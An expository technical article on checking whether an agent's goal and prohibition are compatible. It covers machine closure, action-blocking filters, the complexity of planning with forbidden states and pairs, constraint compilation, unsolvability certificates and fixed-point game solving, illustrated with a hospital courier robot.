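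In ATL the agents choose their actions at the same time. Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies*, add the order in which they choose. In one example, agents a and b each pick one of two options, and b wins if the picks match. If they pick at the same time, b can't guarantee a win, because a might pick the other option. If b picks after a, it can guarantee a win by copying a's pick. Newman and colleagues also show that a coalition keeps its guarantees after a change of order if each member can still respond to every opponent it could respond to before. But moving after the lift wouldn't give the courier the guarantee it needs, because the courier has no good response if the lift has failed.

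### When weaker conditions are enough

If the agent's actions determine the run, one run that meets both the goal and the prohibition is enough for compatibility, because the agent can repeat that run's actions and will get the same result. Each strategy has exactly one run, so "on every run" and "on some run" mean the same thing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives the corresponding result for a matrix with a single column, where an agent can ensure any set that contains at least one of the entries.

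Being able to guarantee the goal and the prohibition separately is still not enough in this case. Without the "long" action, the outcome depends only on the robot, but each guarantee still needs a different strategy. Certainty about the outcome means only that the robot can guarantee any run that is possible.

Two guarantees can be combined when they belong to different agents. By the principle of superadditivity in coalition logic, if coalitions C and D have no members in common, and C can guarantee φ and D can guarantee ψ, then C and D together can guarantee φ ∧ ψ. This holds because C has a joint action that secures φ whatever everyone else does, including D, and D has one that secures ψ whatever C does. If both coalitions take these actions, the result satisfies φ and ψ.

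By taking "long", the robot guarantees that it delivers through the lobby unless the lift fails. If an engineer can keep the lift running, the two of them together can guarantee delivery through the lobby. The robot can't combine its own two guarantees this way, because one requires it to stay at the dock and the other requires it to leave.

Giving the goal to one agent and the prohibition to another does not necessarily remove a clash, because each agent's guarantee must hold whatever the other does. Suppose a guard can guarantee that the robot never enters the ward by keeping the door shut. The robot then cannot guarantee delivery by itself, because the guard may shut it out on a day when the lift has failed. Superadditivity therefore does not apply, since the robot has no guarantee of delivery to combine with the guard's guarantee.

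It also assumes that the two coalitions can carry out their actions at the same time. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) calls this assumption the independence of agents and develops a logic without it. The assumption fails when, for example, two robots can each ride in a lift that holds only one, because they have no joint action in which both ride. Agents' ability to combine strategies when they form a coalition also makes reasoning harder. Pauly showed that deciding whether some game satisfies a given formula of coalition logic is PSPACE-complete, and traced the difficulty to this ability. Without it, the problem would be NP-complete.

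### Adding to the repertoire

An extra action that the agent is free to leave unused can't make a compatible goal and prohibition incompatible.

In a Cartesian frame, the new action adds rows and leaves the old ones alone, so every set that contained a whole row still does. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example of a driver who rates each trip by how much she likes the outcome:

| | rain | cloud | sun |
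|---|---|---|---|
| seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road, discovered later | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Before she discovers the country road, the driver can guarantee a trip she rates at 5 or better. Afterwards she can guarantee a 6, along with everything she could guarantee before.

The argument depends on the old rows staying the same. If a hospital builds a ramp for its robot, the building work might sometimes block the lobby. The old strategies then have new runs, and one of these may break a requirement. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* gives an example in which the umbrella matrix gains a column for a meteor that strikes before the agent is born. The agent can no longer ensure that it carries an umbrella, only that either it carries one or a meteor strikes.

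### Machine closure

Software engineers have a different test for whether a goal and a prohibition fit together. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport introduced it, under the name "machine closure", in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*. Lamport's *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (2019) gives a short definition. If S is a safety property and L is a liveness property, the pair is machine closed when:

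Every finite sequence of states that satisfies S can be extended to an infinite one that satisfies S ∧ L.

S normally includes the rules of the system as well as the prohibition, so it describes the histories that are both possible and permitted. Machine closure then means that no permitted history is a dead end for the goal. (A run that ends counts as one that repeats its last state forever.)

In one of Lamport's examples, a number starts at 1, and each change multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The goal is for the number to be odd infinitely often. The rules allow multiplication by 2, 4 or 6, but after one such step the number is even forever. The rules and the goal together aren't machine closed, because the rules permit steps that the goal implicitly excludes. The article *Machine Closure* (2020) warns that by taking only permitted steps, "we can 'paint ourselves into a corner'".

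Under Alpern and Schneider's definition, a goal can count as a liveness property and still rule out histories that the system's own rules allow, because the definition accepts continuations that the system can't produce. Dederichs and Weber called this an anomaly. *Comments on Safety and Liveness from a Methodological Point of View* (1991), a reply to them, agrees that most reasonable specifications will avoid it, and identifies those that do as the machine-closed ones.

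Machine closure is easy to confuse with compatibility, but neither implies the other. The original courier is machine closed. Its permitted histories end at the dock, in the lobby or at the pharmacy, and from each of these places some continuation completes the delivery without entering the ward. From the dock, that continuation is to choose "long" and have the lift work. Machine closure requires only that such a continuation exist, even if it depends on the lift working. The courier fails compatibility because compatibility doesn't allow that dependence.

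In the reverse case, the robot has the safe action "ramp" to the lobby. It also has an action "store", which leads from the dock to a storeroom whose door locks behind it, so that afterwards it can only wait. The goal and the prohibition are compatible, since the robot can take the ramp and ignore the storeroom. But a robot that enters the storeroom has broken no rule and can never deliver, so the pair isn't machine closed.

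| Building | Compatible? | Machine closed? |
|---|---|---|
| original courier | no | yes |
| with the ramp | yes | yes |
| with the storeroom | no | no |
| with the ramp and the storeroom | yes | no |

The courier example shows that machine closure does not imply compatibility, but it depends on the lift, which the agent does not control. If the agent's actions determine the run and its starting state is permitted, machine closure does imply compatibility. It guarantees that the history containing only the starting state has a continuation that meets both the goal and the prohibition, and the agent can follow that continuation.

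*Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) makes the corresponding distinction between a complete program, in which every step belongs to the program, and a partial program, which shares its state with an environment. Suppose a program must perform some action infinitely often if the action is available infinitely often. This requirement is machine closed for a complete program, and it is a common assumption about scheduling. But no strategy can guarantee it for a partial program, because the environment can forever keep making the action available and withdrawing it before the program can move.

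### Whose step breaks the prohibition

Abadi and Lamport explain such failures by pointing out that a specification may constrain the environment, which the system can't control. Any run that breaks a safety property has a first step that breaks it, so we can tell whether the system or the environment took that step. The robot breaks the ban on the ward if it takes "short", but if it takes "long" and the lift fails, the lift breaks the ban. Although the ban looks like a rule for the robot, it therefore also constrains the lift.

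A specification can permit runs that a system cannot safely aim for. Its realisable part consists of the runs that can result from strategies guaranteed to satisfy it. This excludes runs in which the environment could have caused a failure but happened not to. In the courier example, the ban on the ward permits the trip through the lobby, but its realisable part contains only the run in which the robot waits at the dock forever, because any attempt to leave risks entering the ward. Waiting forever conflicts with the goal, so the robot cannot guarantee that it will meet both the goal and the ban.

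Checking whether the realisable parts of the two requirements share a run is a quick way to detect some incompatibilities. Any strategy that guarantees both requirements produces runs that lie in both parts, so if the parts share no run, the requirements are incompatible. A shared run doesn't prove that they are compatible, because one strategy may produce it while guaranteeing the goal and a different one while guaranteeing the prohibition.

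### Blocking forbidden actions

These distinctions matter to anyone who controls an agent by blocking forbidden actions and letting it choose among the rest. Suppose the hospital installs a filter between the robot and its motors. In the building with the ramp and the storeroom, the filter blocks "short", which leads into the ward, and "long", which may lead there. It allows "store", which doesn't violate the prohibition. The robot then can't enter the ward, but it may lock itself in the storeroom even though a safe delivery was available.

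The hospital can prevent this by forbidding the storeroom too. The same runs still meet the combined specification, because no run that visits the storeroom ever reaches the pharmacy. The change only moves a restriction from the goal, which the filter doesn't check, into the prohibition. Such a repair always exists, because any property can be written as a machine-closed pair, as Lamport notes in the forum thread *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*.

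With the original courier, the robot may end up in the ward if the filter allows "long", and can only wait if the filter blocks it. Checking for machine closure does not reveal this problem, because the check counts a continuation as available even when it depends on the lift cooperating.

Abadi and Lamport define a stronger condition, machine-realisability, for systems that share the world with an environment. It requires that every permitted history could have been produced by a strategy that guarantees both requirements on all its runs. The building with the ramp meets this condition once the filter blocks "short" and "long". The robot may wait any number of times, and whenever it stops waiting it can still guarantee safe delivery. More generally, a filter can ensure this by allowing an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region, which a fixed-point algorithm can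 compute.

Even then the robot may wait forever. Each wait is harmless and leaves a safe delivery within reach, so the filter does not block it. Abadi and Lamport observe that a system that does nothing satisfies any safety property, which is why they add liveness requirements. The robot needs something besides the filter to make it leave the dock, either a deadline or a strategy that chooses "ramp".

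Lamport advised in 2019 that system specifications should be machine closed, because otherwise a reader can't tell from the next-step rule alone whether a step is allowed. Abadi and Lamport were less strict in 1993. They cited a database specification that was simpler because it lacked machine closure, and argued that permitting some unachievable behaviour does no harm as long as the whole specification is realisable. That is reasonable when a designer works out a complete strategy in advance and the agent follows it, but it is poor advice for a filter, because an agent free to take any permitted step may take one that makes the goal impossible.

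## Checking when every action has one outcome

If every action has one outcome, a designer can predict where any sequence of actions will lead. Checking whether a goal and a prohibition are compatible then amounts to searching a map for a route, which is quick even on a large map. The check becomes much harder if the prohibition concerns combinations of states, or if the designer describes the environment by rules instead of drawing the whole map.

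### Delete and search

The procedure uses a map of the environment with a point for each state and an arrow for each action. Each arrow goes from the state where the agent takes the action to the state it leads to. The procedure has three steps.

1. Delete every forbidden state, together with all arrows into and out of it. If this removes the starting state, the answer is no.
2. Search for a path from the starting state to a goal state.
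3. Check that from this goal state the run can either end or continue forever without entering a forbidden state. If it can't, try the other goal states that the search can reach.

The goal and the prohibition are compatible exactly when some goal state passes steps 2 and 3. Suppose the courier's lift never fails. Deleting the ward removes "short" and leaves "wait", "long" and the lobby's "on". The search finds the path D, L, P, and the run ends at the pharmacy, so the goal and the prohibition are compatible.

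Step 3 covers agents that can't halt at will, such as a robot that must leave the pharmacy by an exit into the ward. Such an agent's run can end only in a state that had no actions on the original map. If step 1 removed the pharmacy's only exit, a run still can't end there, because the robot has to use that exit in reality. If the agent may stop at any time, the designer can skip step 3.

The step also assumes that the prohibition applies however long the run lasts. Under the limit of |E × Ac| actions that Laurence and colleagues use, the robot could wait at the dock and make its delivery with the last action that counts. It would then enter the ward after the limit, which would not count as a violation.

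The procedure returns yes exactly when some strategy guarantees both requirements. If it returns yes, the agent can follow the path it found and then the safe continuation, and this single run meets both requirements. Conversely, if some strategy guarantees both requirements, its single run never enters a forbidden state. The deletion therefore removes none of the run's steps, and step 2 can find the part up to the first goal state. After that, the run either ends or goes on forever without entering a forbidden state, so the goal state passes step 3.

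The proof doesn't cover the original courier. A search that treats each possible outcome as an arrow finds D, L, P there too, even though the lift may fail.

An ordinary search looks at each state and each arrow at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the map. If the machine may guess, the check needs memory that grows only with the logarithm of the map's size, because the machine can guess the path one step at a time and store only the current state and a count of steps. For step 3, it guesses a path that either reaches a state where the run ends or takes as many further steps as there are states. A path of the second kind must visit some state twice, so it contains a loop that the agent can repeat forever.

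The problem is therefore in NL, and Dunne, Laurence and Wooldridge proved that it is NL-complete. Deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one given point to another is already NL-complete without any prohibition, so adding forbidden states to a goal leaves the problem in the same complexity class.

### A three-by-three grid

Suppose a robot moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, on this grid. It starts at 1, must reach 9 and may stop there.

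| 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

There are six shortest routes, each with two moves right and two moves down. Four of them go through square 5, the centre. If the designer forbids that square, two shortest routes remain, 1–2–3–6–9 and 1–4–7–8–9, so the goal is still compatible with the prohibition.

If the designer forbids the whole diagonal of 3, 5 and 7, no route to square 9 remains, however long. Squares 2 and 4 are one move from the start at square 1, the diagonal squares are two moves away, 6 and 8 are three, and 9 is four. Each move changes the robot's distance from the start by exactly one, so to reach square 9 it must at some point be two moves from the start, on the diagonal.

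The diagonal is a short proof of incompatibility. Anyone who doubts the answer can check that the forbidden squares separate the start from the goal, without listing the routes, of which there are infinitely many if the robot may double back. If the agent may stop at the goal, every incompatible pair on a map has a similar proof, which is the set of states that the search reached after the deletion. No state in this set is a goal state, and none has an arrow to a permitted state outside the set. Here the set is {1, 2, 4}.

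### Forbidden pairs

The speed of delete-and-search depends on having a map and a list of states to delete. Stating the problem in other ways can make it much harder, even though every action still has one outcome.

| Environment | Prohibition | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| a map of states and arrows | a set of states | NL-complete |
| a map of states and arrows | pairs of states, at most one from each | NP-complete |
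| a program that responds to the whole history, with a limit on the run's length | a set of states | NP-complete |
| facts, and rules for changing them | a set of states | PSPACE-complete |

Adding two rules to the grid with the centre forbidden makes the goal and the prohibition incompatible. The robot may not visit both 2 and 6, and it may not visit both 4 and 8. Each of these four squares is permitted by itself, but the first rule excludes the route along the top and right, and the second excludes the only other route, along the left and bottom.

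Delete-and-search can reach this answer only by trying every way of deleting one square from each pair. With two pairs that takes four searches, all of which fail. With thirty pairs it takes more than a billion. The designer could instead add to each state a record of which squares the agent has visited, but each pair has three possible records (neither square, only the first, or only the second), so twenty pairs would replace each state with about 3.5 billion states.

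The problem is NP-complete, so no method is likely to avoid this growth in general. It is in NP because an algorithm can quickly check whether a given route obeys the rules. *Detecting autocatalytic cores* (Bendeks and Kuperberg, 2026) gives a short proof that it is NP-hard, by reduction from 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. An instance of 3SAT is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

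The reduction turns the list into a corridor with one section per clause. Each section has three parallel rooms, one for each item in the clause, and the robot must go through one of them to reach the next section. Two rooms form a forbidden pair if one stands for a variable and the other for its negation. A robot that reaches the end without visiting both rooms of any forbidden pair has picked one item from every clause, and all of those items can be true together, which satisfies the list. Conversely, an assignment that satisfies the list makes at least one item in each clause true, so the robot can go through the room for a true item in every section. A fast algorithm for forbidden pairs would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

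In this corridor, one room may belong to several pairs. Bendeks and Kuperberg replace each such room with a row of rooms, one for each pair it belongs to, so the problem stays NP-complete even when no state is in more than one pair. They needed this version for a chemistry question about whether a network of reactions contains a set of substances that can together increase the amount of every substance in the set.

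Some patterns of pairs are easier. *Almost Disjoint Paths and Separating by Forbidden Pairs* (2022) reviews the known cases and notes that an efficient algorithm exists if the pairs are hierarchical, meaning nested or separate like brackets in a formula. But *Complexity of the path avoiding forbidden pairs problem revisited* (2011) proves that the problem is NP-hard when all the pairs overlap, even on a map without loops. In the first part of its construction, the route sets the truth value of each variable, and in the second it goes through the clauses, so every pair has one end in each part.

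The number of forbidden pairs matters less than the number of states needed to cover them. *Kernel Bounds for Path and Cycle Problems* (2011) considers a small set X containing at least one state from every pair. For each subset of X, an algorithm can assume that the route may visit no other states in X, delete those other states and the forbidden partners of the states in the subset, and then search as usual. If a hospital has a hundred rules of the form "not both the isolation room and room n", X needs to contain only the isolation room, and two searches are enough.

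Allowing some rules to be broken helps little in the general case. An algorithm that found the route breaking the fewest pairs would also show whether any route breaks none, which is the original problem. Choosing the pairs can be harder still. *Almost Disjoint Paths* proves that deciding whether a security team can pick pairs that together block every route is Σ₂P-complete. The class Σ₂P contains NP, and theorists believe it is larger.

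### Environments with a memory or a short description

Stewart showed that environments that respond to the whole history are hard to plan in even if they have only two states, "goal" and "not yet", and two actions, "left" and "right". The proof constructs an environment that runs a computation with at most two choices at each step, which the agent makes by going left or right. The state changes to "goal" if the computation accepts and otherwise stays at "not yet", so the agent sees no sign of progress before it reaches the goal.

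This makes reaching a goal NP-complete, and Stewart proved the same for avoiding a bad state. The combined problem is also in NP as long as every action has one outcome, because an algorithm can replay a proposed sequence of actions and check both requirements. The result depends on Stewart's choice to set the limit on a run's length as a separate number in the problem. Under a limit of |E × Ac|, two states and two actions would allow only four moves, giving sixteen sequences to try. If the limit is exponentially larger, as Stewart recommends for prohibitions, the problem becomes NEXPTIME-complete and so provably outside NP.

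Planners usually work in environments that depend only on the current state but have too many states to list. In STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, a state is the set of facts that are currently true. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Thirty facts can describe more than a billion states. Tom Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete.

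A plan can be too long to serve as a certificate. For example, thirty switches might start in a row, all off. The agent can turn on a switch only if all the switches to its right are on, and doing so turns those off again. The switches then count upwards in binary, and turning them all on takes 2³⁰ − 1 actions, again more than a billion. A machine can still search for such a plan using little memory, by guessing one action at a time and storing only the current facts and a step counter. It can also check that each state it reaches is not forbidden, so adding forbidden states leaves the problem PSPACE-complete.

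### Turning rules about whole runs into extra facts

Most planners search for a plan that reaches a goal and have no separate way to handle a rule about the whole run. Designers therefore often compile such rules away, using a program that rewrites the planning task so that its ordinary plans are exactly those that obey the rules.

Version 3.0 of PDDL, the planning community's standard language, added rules of this kind and was used in the 2006 planning competition. In *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025) compile five of them: a condition must always hold, must hold at some time, may hold during at most one unbroken stretch, may hold only after another condition has held, or may hold only if another condition holds at the same time or later.

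To enforce "always not W", their first compiler, LiftedTCORE, works out what must be true before each action for the rule to hold afterwards, and adds that to the action's preconditions. "Short" always leads into the ward, so its new precondition is never true and the robot can't take it. This has the same effect as deleting the ward from the map. For a rule about order, such as "visit the lobby before the pharmacy", the compiler must also track what has happened. It adds a fact, "lobby seen", which becomes true when the robot enters the lobby, and blocks any action that would lead to the pharmacy while that fact is false.

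Designers can forbid a particular sequence in the same way. *A Conflict-driven Interface between Symbolic Planning and Nonlinear Constraint Solving* (2022) does this when a robot's geometry rules out a sequence of states that had seemed possible. To forbid 2–5–8 on the grid, the designer adds three markers, which switch on when the robot has just visited 2, 2–5 and 2–5–8 respectively. The first two switch off if the robot departs from the sequence. The third stays on, and the new goal requires it to be off. Of the six shortest routes, this excludes only 1–2–5–8–9. To forbid a sequence of actions, the designer needs only a counter that records how much of it the agent has just performed.

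Each rule adds only a few facts, so the rewritten task stays short. The number of states those facts describe still grows exponentially, and the planner's search now has to deal with that growth. Compilation is therefore consistent with the NP-completeness of forbidden pairs.

How well a planner copes with a compiled task depends on the task's form. Planners commonly ground a task by making a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects it could involve. The older compiler TCORE needs a grounded task as input, but the new compilers LiftedTCORE and LCC do not. Mantenoglou and colleagues tested all three on 280 problems with the planner LAMA. The new compilers produced tasks with seven or eight actions on average, compared with about 21,000 for TCORE. They took less than a tenth of a second, while TCORE took around five seconds. But LAMA solved 246 problems with LCC, 245 with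 TCORE and 238 with LiftedTCORE. LAMA does its own grounding, so the shorter tasks did little to reduce its work.

A fourth compiler, which translates rules into automata, reached only 158. Most of that gap comes from two families of problems it doesn't support. On the 200 problems it could accept, LCC led 173 to 158.

Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, also use automata and can compile any LTLf formula. Extra facts record the current state of each formula's automaton, and another fact, "Valid", is true at the start. An action that breaks a rule remains possible but deletes "Valid". The goal requires "Valid" and no action restores it, so the planner can detect immediately that the branch cannot reach the goal. Compilation took roughly 30 to 80 milliseconds per added rule.

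They also tried using preconditions to block the offending actions. On two of three robot tasks, the planner then ran out of time after a few rules, and on the third it ran out of memory before planning began. There can be several ways to satisfy each rule, and the planner's translator copies the action for every combination. Fifteen rules with three options each could produce over 14 million copies of one action.

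Zaman and Neary's method and three others, including TCORE, solved all 30 problems in an older benchmark set, some with as many as 128 rules. LCC and LiftedTCORE solved 22, though LCC was the fastest on the 11 problems that every method solved. Mantenoglou and colleagues also found TCORE the best of their compilers on problems with hundreds of rules. Compilers that avoid grounding seem to suit problems with many objects and a few rules, but not problems with many rules.

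### Proving that no plan exists

Anyone can check a plan that a planner outputs by following its steps, but when the planner reports that no plan exists, the user has to trust the program unless it also supplies a proof. Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert introduced certificates of unsolvability in 2017 to provide such proofs.

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) builds its certificates from an invariant, a property that an agent's actions can't change from true to false. A certificate must establish that the property is true in the starting state, that every available action preserves it, and that it is false in every goal state. The agent can therefore never reach the goal.

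In the grid with a forbidden diagonal, the property is "the robot is on 1, 2 or 4". It is true at the start and false at 9. The robot has eight moves from these three squares. Four stay within the set, and the prohibition removes the other four because they enter the diagonal.

A certificate can describe the states with a condition instead of listing them. On a 1,000-by-1,000 grid, the condition "row plus column is at most 1,000" describes all 499,500 squares on the starting side of the forbidden diagonal.

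The certificates of Dold and colleagues can also cover limits on a plan's cost, including deadlines. Suppose the small grid has no forbidden squares but the robot must arrive within three moves. The invariant is that the robot's distance from the start is never greater than the number of moves it has made. Square 9 is at distance four, so the robot can't meet the deadline. Dold and colleagues write such arguments as inequalities over variables that are 0 or 1, and an independent program can check them. They also show how to make A*, a widely used search algorithm, produce these certificates with modest overhead.

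Not every incompatible pair will have a short certificate. If every unsolvable STRIPS task had a short certificate that an algorithm could check in polynomial time, NP would equal PSPACE, which few theorists expect. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) note in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that certificates can therefore be exponentially long in the worst case, although those of Eriksson and colleagues are short for large classes of tasks.

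Wang and Abdulaziz certify tasks in which actions take time and can overlap. Their method first translates the task into another formalism, so a mistake in the translation could yield a valid proof about the wrong task. They guard against this by verifying the method in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs. They found the system practical in experiments.

A planner that gives up without finding a plan has not proved that none exists. This matters most for hybrid systems, which combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as a car whose speed varies between gear shifts. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) notes that planning for these systems is undecidable in general, so a failed search may mean either that no plan exists or that the planner couldn't find one. Sarwar's method tries to prove that no plan exists within a fixed bound. In a finite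 environment where only the current state matters, a bound equal to the number of states is enough to settle whether the agent can reach the goal without entering a forbidden state, because a shortest route never visits a state twice.

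## Checking when the environment can respond

Deleting the ward and searching for a route gives the wrong answer for the original courier, because the search assumes the robot can choose whether the lift works. A correct check models the problem as the game described earlier, in which the robot chooses the action and the environment chooses the outcome. If only the current state matters, two short computations determine whether the robot can win. The first finds the states from which the robot can obey the prohibition forever, and the second works backwards from the goal within those states.

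### Two fixed points

Both computations repeat a single step. For a set of states X, the step finds every state from which the agent can make sure that its next state is in X:

Pre(X) = {s : some action a has τ(s, a) ≠ ∅ and τ(s, a) ⊆ X}

The agent picks the action but the environment picks the outcome, so the agent needs just one action whose possible outcomes are all in X. The lobby is in Pre({P}) because "on" leads only to the pharmacy. The dock is not in Pre({L}) because "long" may also lead to the ward.

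Let E be the set of all states and End the set of states where runs end. The two computations are then:

Safe = νX. (E ∖ B) ∩ (End ∪ Pre(X))

Win = μY. Safe ∩ (G ∪ Pre(Y))

A fixed point of such a formula is a set that the formula returns unchanged. The symbol ν stands for the greatest fixed point and μ for the least.

The computation of Safe starts with all the states and applies the formula repeatedly. The first round removes the forbidden states, and each later round removes the states where every action might lead to one already removed. The computation of Win starts with the empty set. The first round adds the goal states that are in Safe, and each later round adds the states in Safe where some action leads only to states already in the set. Win is the winning region, so the goal and the prohibition are compatible exactly when the starting state is in it.

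A larger X can only make Pre(X) larger, so a state that leaves the first set never returns, and a state that joins the second never leaves. With n states, each set can therefore change at most n times, so both computations end. A good implementation of the second computation keeps a count, for each state and action, of the outcomes not yet in the set, and adds the state when one of its counts reaches zero. The program then looks at each outcome only once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the table.

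*Two-Player Game Structures for Generalized Planning and Agent Composition* (De Giacomo, Felli and colleagues, 2010) solves several planning problems with fixed points of this kind. In its games, the environment moves first and the agent replies. The game's state stores the agent's chosen action so that the agent commits before it sees the outcome, and play begins with a dummy action that changes nothing.

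### The courier with and without a ramp

For the courier, the first computation removes only the ward. The dock stays because "wait" leads back to it, the lobby stays because "on" leads to the pharmacy, and the pharmacy stays because runs end there. Safe is therefore {D, L, P}.

The second computation gives different results for the original building and for the building with "ramp", the action that always leads from the dock to the lobby:

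| Round | Original courier | Courier with "ramp" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | P |
| 2 | P, L | P, L |
| 3 | no change | P, L, D |
| 4 | | no change |

In the original building, the dock can't be added to the set in round 3. "Wait" leads back to the dock, which is not in the set, "short" leads to the ward, and "long" may lead there too. The winning region is {L, P}, and the robot starts outside it, so the goal and the prohibition are incompatible. With the ramp, the dock is added, and the goal and the prohibition are compatible.

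The computation also provides the strategy. For each state that joins the winning region, the program records the action that allowed it to join, which is "on" for the lobby and "ramp" for the dock. Every outcome of a recorded action is a state that joined in an earlier round, so each move brings the robot closer to the goal, and it delivers within two actions. The strategy depends only on the robot's current location. Choosing any action that keeps the robot inside the winning region isn't enough, because "wait" does that too without bringing the robot closer to the goal.

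Endless waiting also explains why the prohibition uses the greatest fixed point and the goal uses the least. For the original courier, both formulas have the same two fixed points, {L, P} and {D, L, P}. The dock belongs to the larger set only through circular reasoning, because "wait" leads back to the dock, which is in the set. This reasoning is sound for a prohibition, since a robot that keeps waiting stays out of the ward, but for a goal it would count endless waiting as success.

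The order of the computations matters. Suppose the robot must keep acting and the pharmacy's only exit leads into the ward. The first computation removes the ward, then the pharmacy, then the lobby, and leaves only the dock. No goal state is safe, so the winning region is empty. A designer who skipped this step and worked backwards from the pharmacy, avoiding only the ward, would wrongly classify the lobby as a winning state. Starting there, the robot would make its delivery and then break the prohibition with its next action by entering the ward.

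We still need to show that an agent outside the winning region has no winning strategy, even if its choices can depend on the history of the run. Suppose the agent is in a state in Safe but not in Win. This isn't a goal state, and each action has at least one outcome outside Win, because otherwise the state would have been added to Win. The environment can pick such an outcome every time, so the run never reaches the goal while it stays in Safe. If it leaves Safe, the environment can force it into a forbidden state by retracing the rounds in which the first computation removed states.

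### Deliveries that never stop

If the pharmacy needs a delivery every day, reaching it once isn't enough. Each delivery must also leave the robot able to guarantee the next one. De Giacomo and colleagues write this with one fixed point inside another, where φ is the condition to meet again and again and ⊙ is their version of Pre:

νZ₁. μZ₂. ((φ ∧ ⊙Z₁) ∨ ⊙Z₂)

The inner computation finds the states from which the agent can reach φ and then move to a state in Z₁. The outer computation shrinks Z₁ until it contains only states from which the agent can keep doing this forever. If the robot can return from the pharmacy to the dock and the ramp collapses after one use, the first delivery is safe, but it leaves the robot at the dock with no safe way out. The outer computation therefore rejects that delivery.

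The inner computation restarts each time the outer set changes, so the bound on the running time is quadratic in the size of the game instead of linear. The 2010 paper uses this formula for the agent planning programs described earlier, where φ means that the agent has completed the current request.

### How much harder the game is than the search

The last column of this table gives the complexity of the compatibility question when actions may have several outcomes.

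| Environment | One outcome per action | Several possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| a table of states, actions and outcomes | NL-complete | P-complete |
| a program that responds to the whole history, with a limit on the run's length | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| facts, and rules for changing them | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

EXPTIME contains the problems that an algorithm can solve within 2^p(n) steps, where n is the input size and p is a polynomial. It contains PSPACE and is contained in 2EXPTIME.

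The two fixed points show that the problem in the first row is in P. It is P-complete because a logic circuit can be encoded as a game. Take a circuit of "and" and "or" gates whose inputs are fixed as true or false, and turn each gate into a room. In an "or" room, the agent chooses which of the gate's inputs to visit next. In an "and" room, the agent has only one action, and the environment chooses the input. True inputs are goal states and false inputs are forbidden. An agent that starts at the circuit's output can guarantee success exactly when the output is true, and evaluating such a circuit is a standard P-complete problem. The proof also works if the false inputs are dead ends that aren't forbidden. The problem is therefore P-complete even with the goal alone, and adding a prohibition takes little extra computation.

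In the second row, the agent and the environment can take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. When they finish, the environment's program checks the formula and moves to a goal state if it is true and to a forbidden state if it is false. Deciding whether the first player can force the formula to be true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. An algorithm can solve games of this kind in polynomial memory by exploring one run at a time and storing only that run and the options it has yet to try.

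De Giacomo and colleagues note that, for environments described by facts and rules, their method takes time polynomial in the number of states but exponential in the length of the description. This matches the complexity of conditional planning, which is EXPTIME-complete.

All three rows change for the same reason. When each action has one outcome, a nondeterministic machine can guess the agent's moves. If the environment also has choices, those moves must succeed against every reply. Alternating between "some move" and "every reply" changes each class in the middle column to the one on its right.

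### Runs with no limit

If the environment responds to the whole history and runs have no limit, no algorithm can answer every case. The problem of whether an agent can reach a goal is still recursively enumerable, meaning that some program eventually confirms every yes-instance but may run forever on some of the others. The problem is no longer recursively enumerable if the agent must also obey a prohibition forever, even when every action has only one outcome.

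If a strategy guarantees the goal, there is some number N such that every run reaches the goal within N actions. Otherwise, there would be runs of every length that miss the goal. Since each action has finitely many outcomes, at every step at least one outcome would leave arbitrarily long runs that miss the goal. Following such an outcome each time would produce an infinite run that never reaches the goal, which contradicts the guarantee. A program can therefore try N = 1, 2, 3 and so on, check the finitely many ways of acting for N steps, and stop when it finds one that guarantees the goal.

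No finite number of good steps can show that an agent will keep a prohibition forever, because the next step might violate it. Suppose the environment runs a computer program one step at a time while the agent waits, and moves to a forbidden state if the program halts. The agent keeps the prohibition exactly when the program never halts. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can confirm this for every program that runs forever. If the starting state is also the goal, the agent meets the goal at once, so whether it can meet both the goal and the prohibition depends only on whether it can keep the prohibition.

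For a prohibition alone, the answer "no" has finite evidence. If the agent can't keep the prohibition, the environment can force a violation within some fixed number of steps, and a program can find that number. Adding a goal removes this finite evidence too, because the agent might still reach the goal after more steps than the program has checked.

The courier robot's run ends when it delivers to the pharmacy, so it has to keep out of the ward only until then. A successful strategy therefore finishes after a fixed number of steps, and a program can confirm that it works. This would hold even in an environment with a long memory.

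### From a formula to a game

The usual way to check a specification in LTLf, such as a rule about the order of events, is to turn the formula into a game and solve the game.

It first builds a deterministic automaton that accepts the runs satisfying the formula. For "eventually P and always not W", three automaton states are enough:

- pending, when the robot has visited neither the pharmacy nor the ward
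- done, when it has visited the pharmacy and not the ward
- broken, when it has visited the ward

Only "done" accepts, and nothing leads out of "broken".

Next, the method combines the automaton and the environment into a product whose states each pair a place with an automaton state. The pharmacy appears twice, as (P, done) and (P, broken), depending on how the robot got there. The agent has to reach a pair whose automaton state is accepting. This is a reachability game, so the least fixed point solves it. The computation starts with (P, done), adds (L, pending) and stops before adding (D, pending), which gives the same answer as before.

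The greatest fixed point isn't needed here, because the agent can stop as soon as the automaton accepts, and the automaton has recorded any breach up to that moment.

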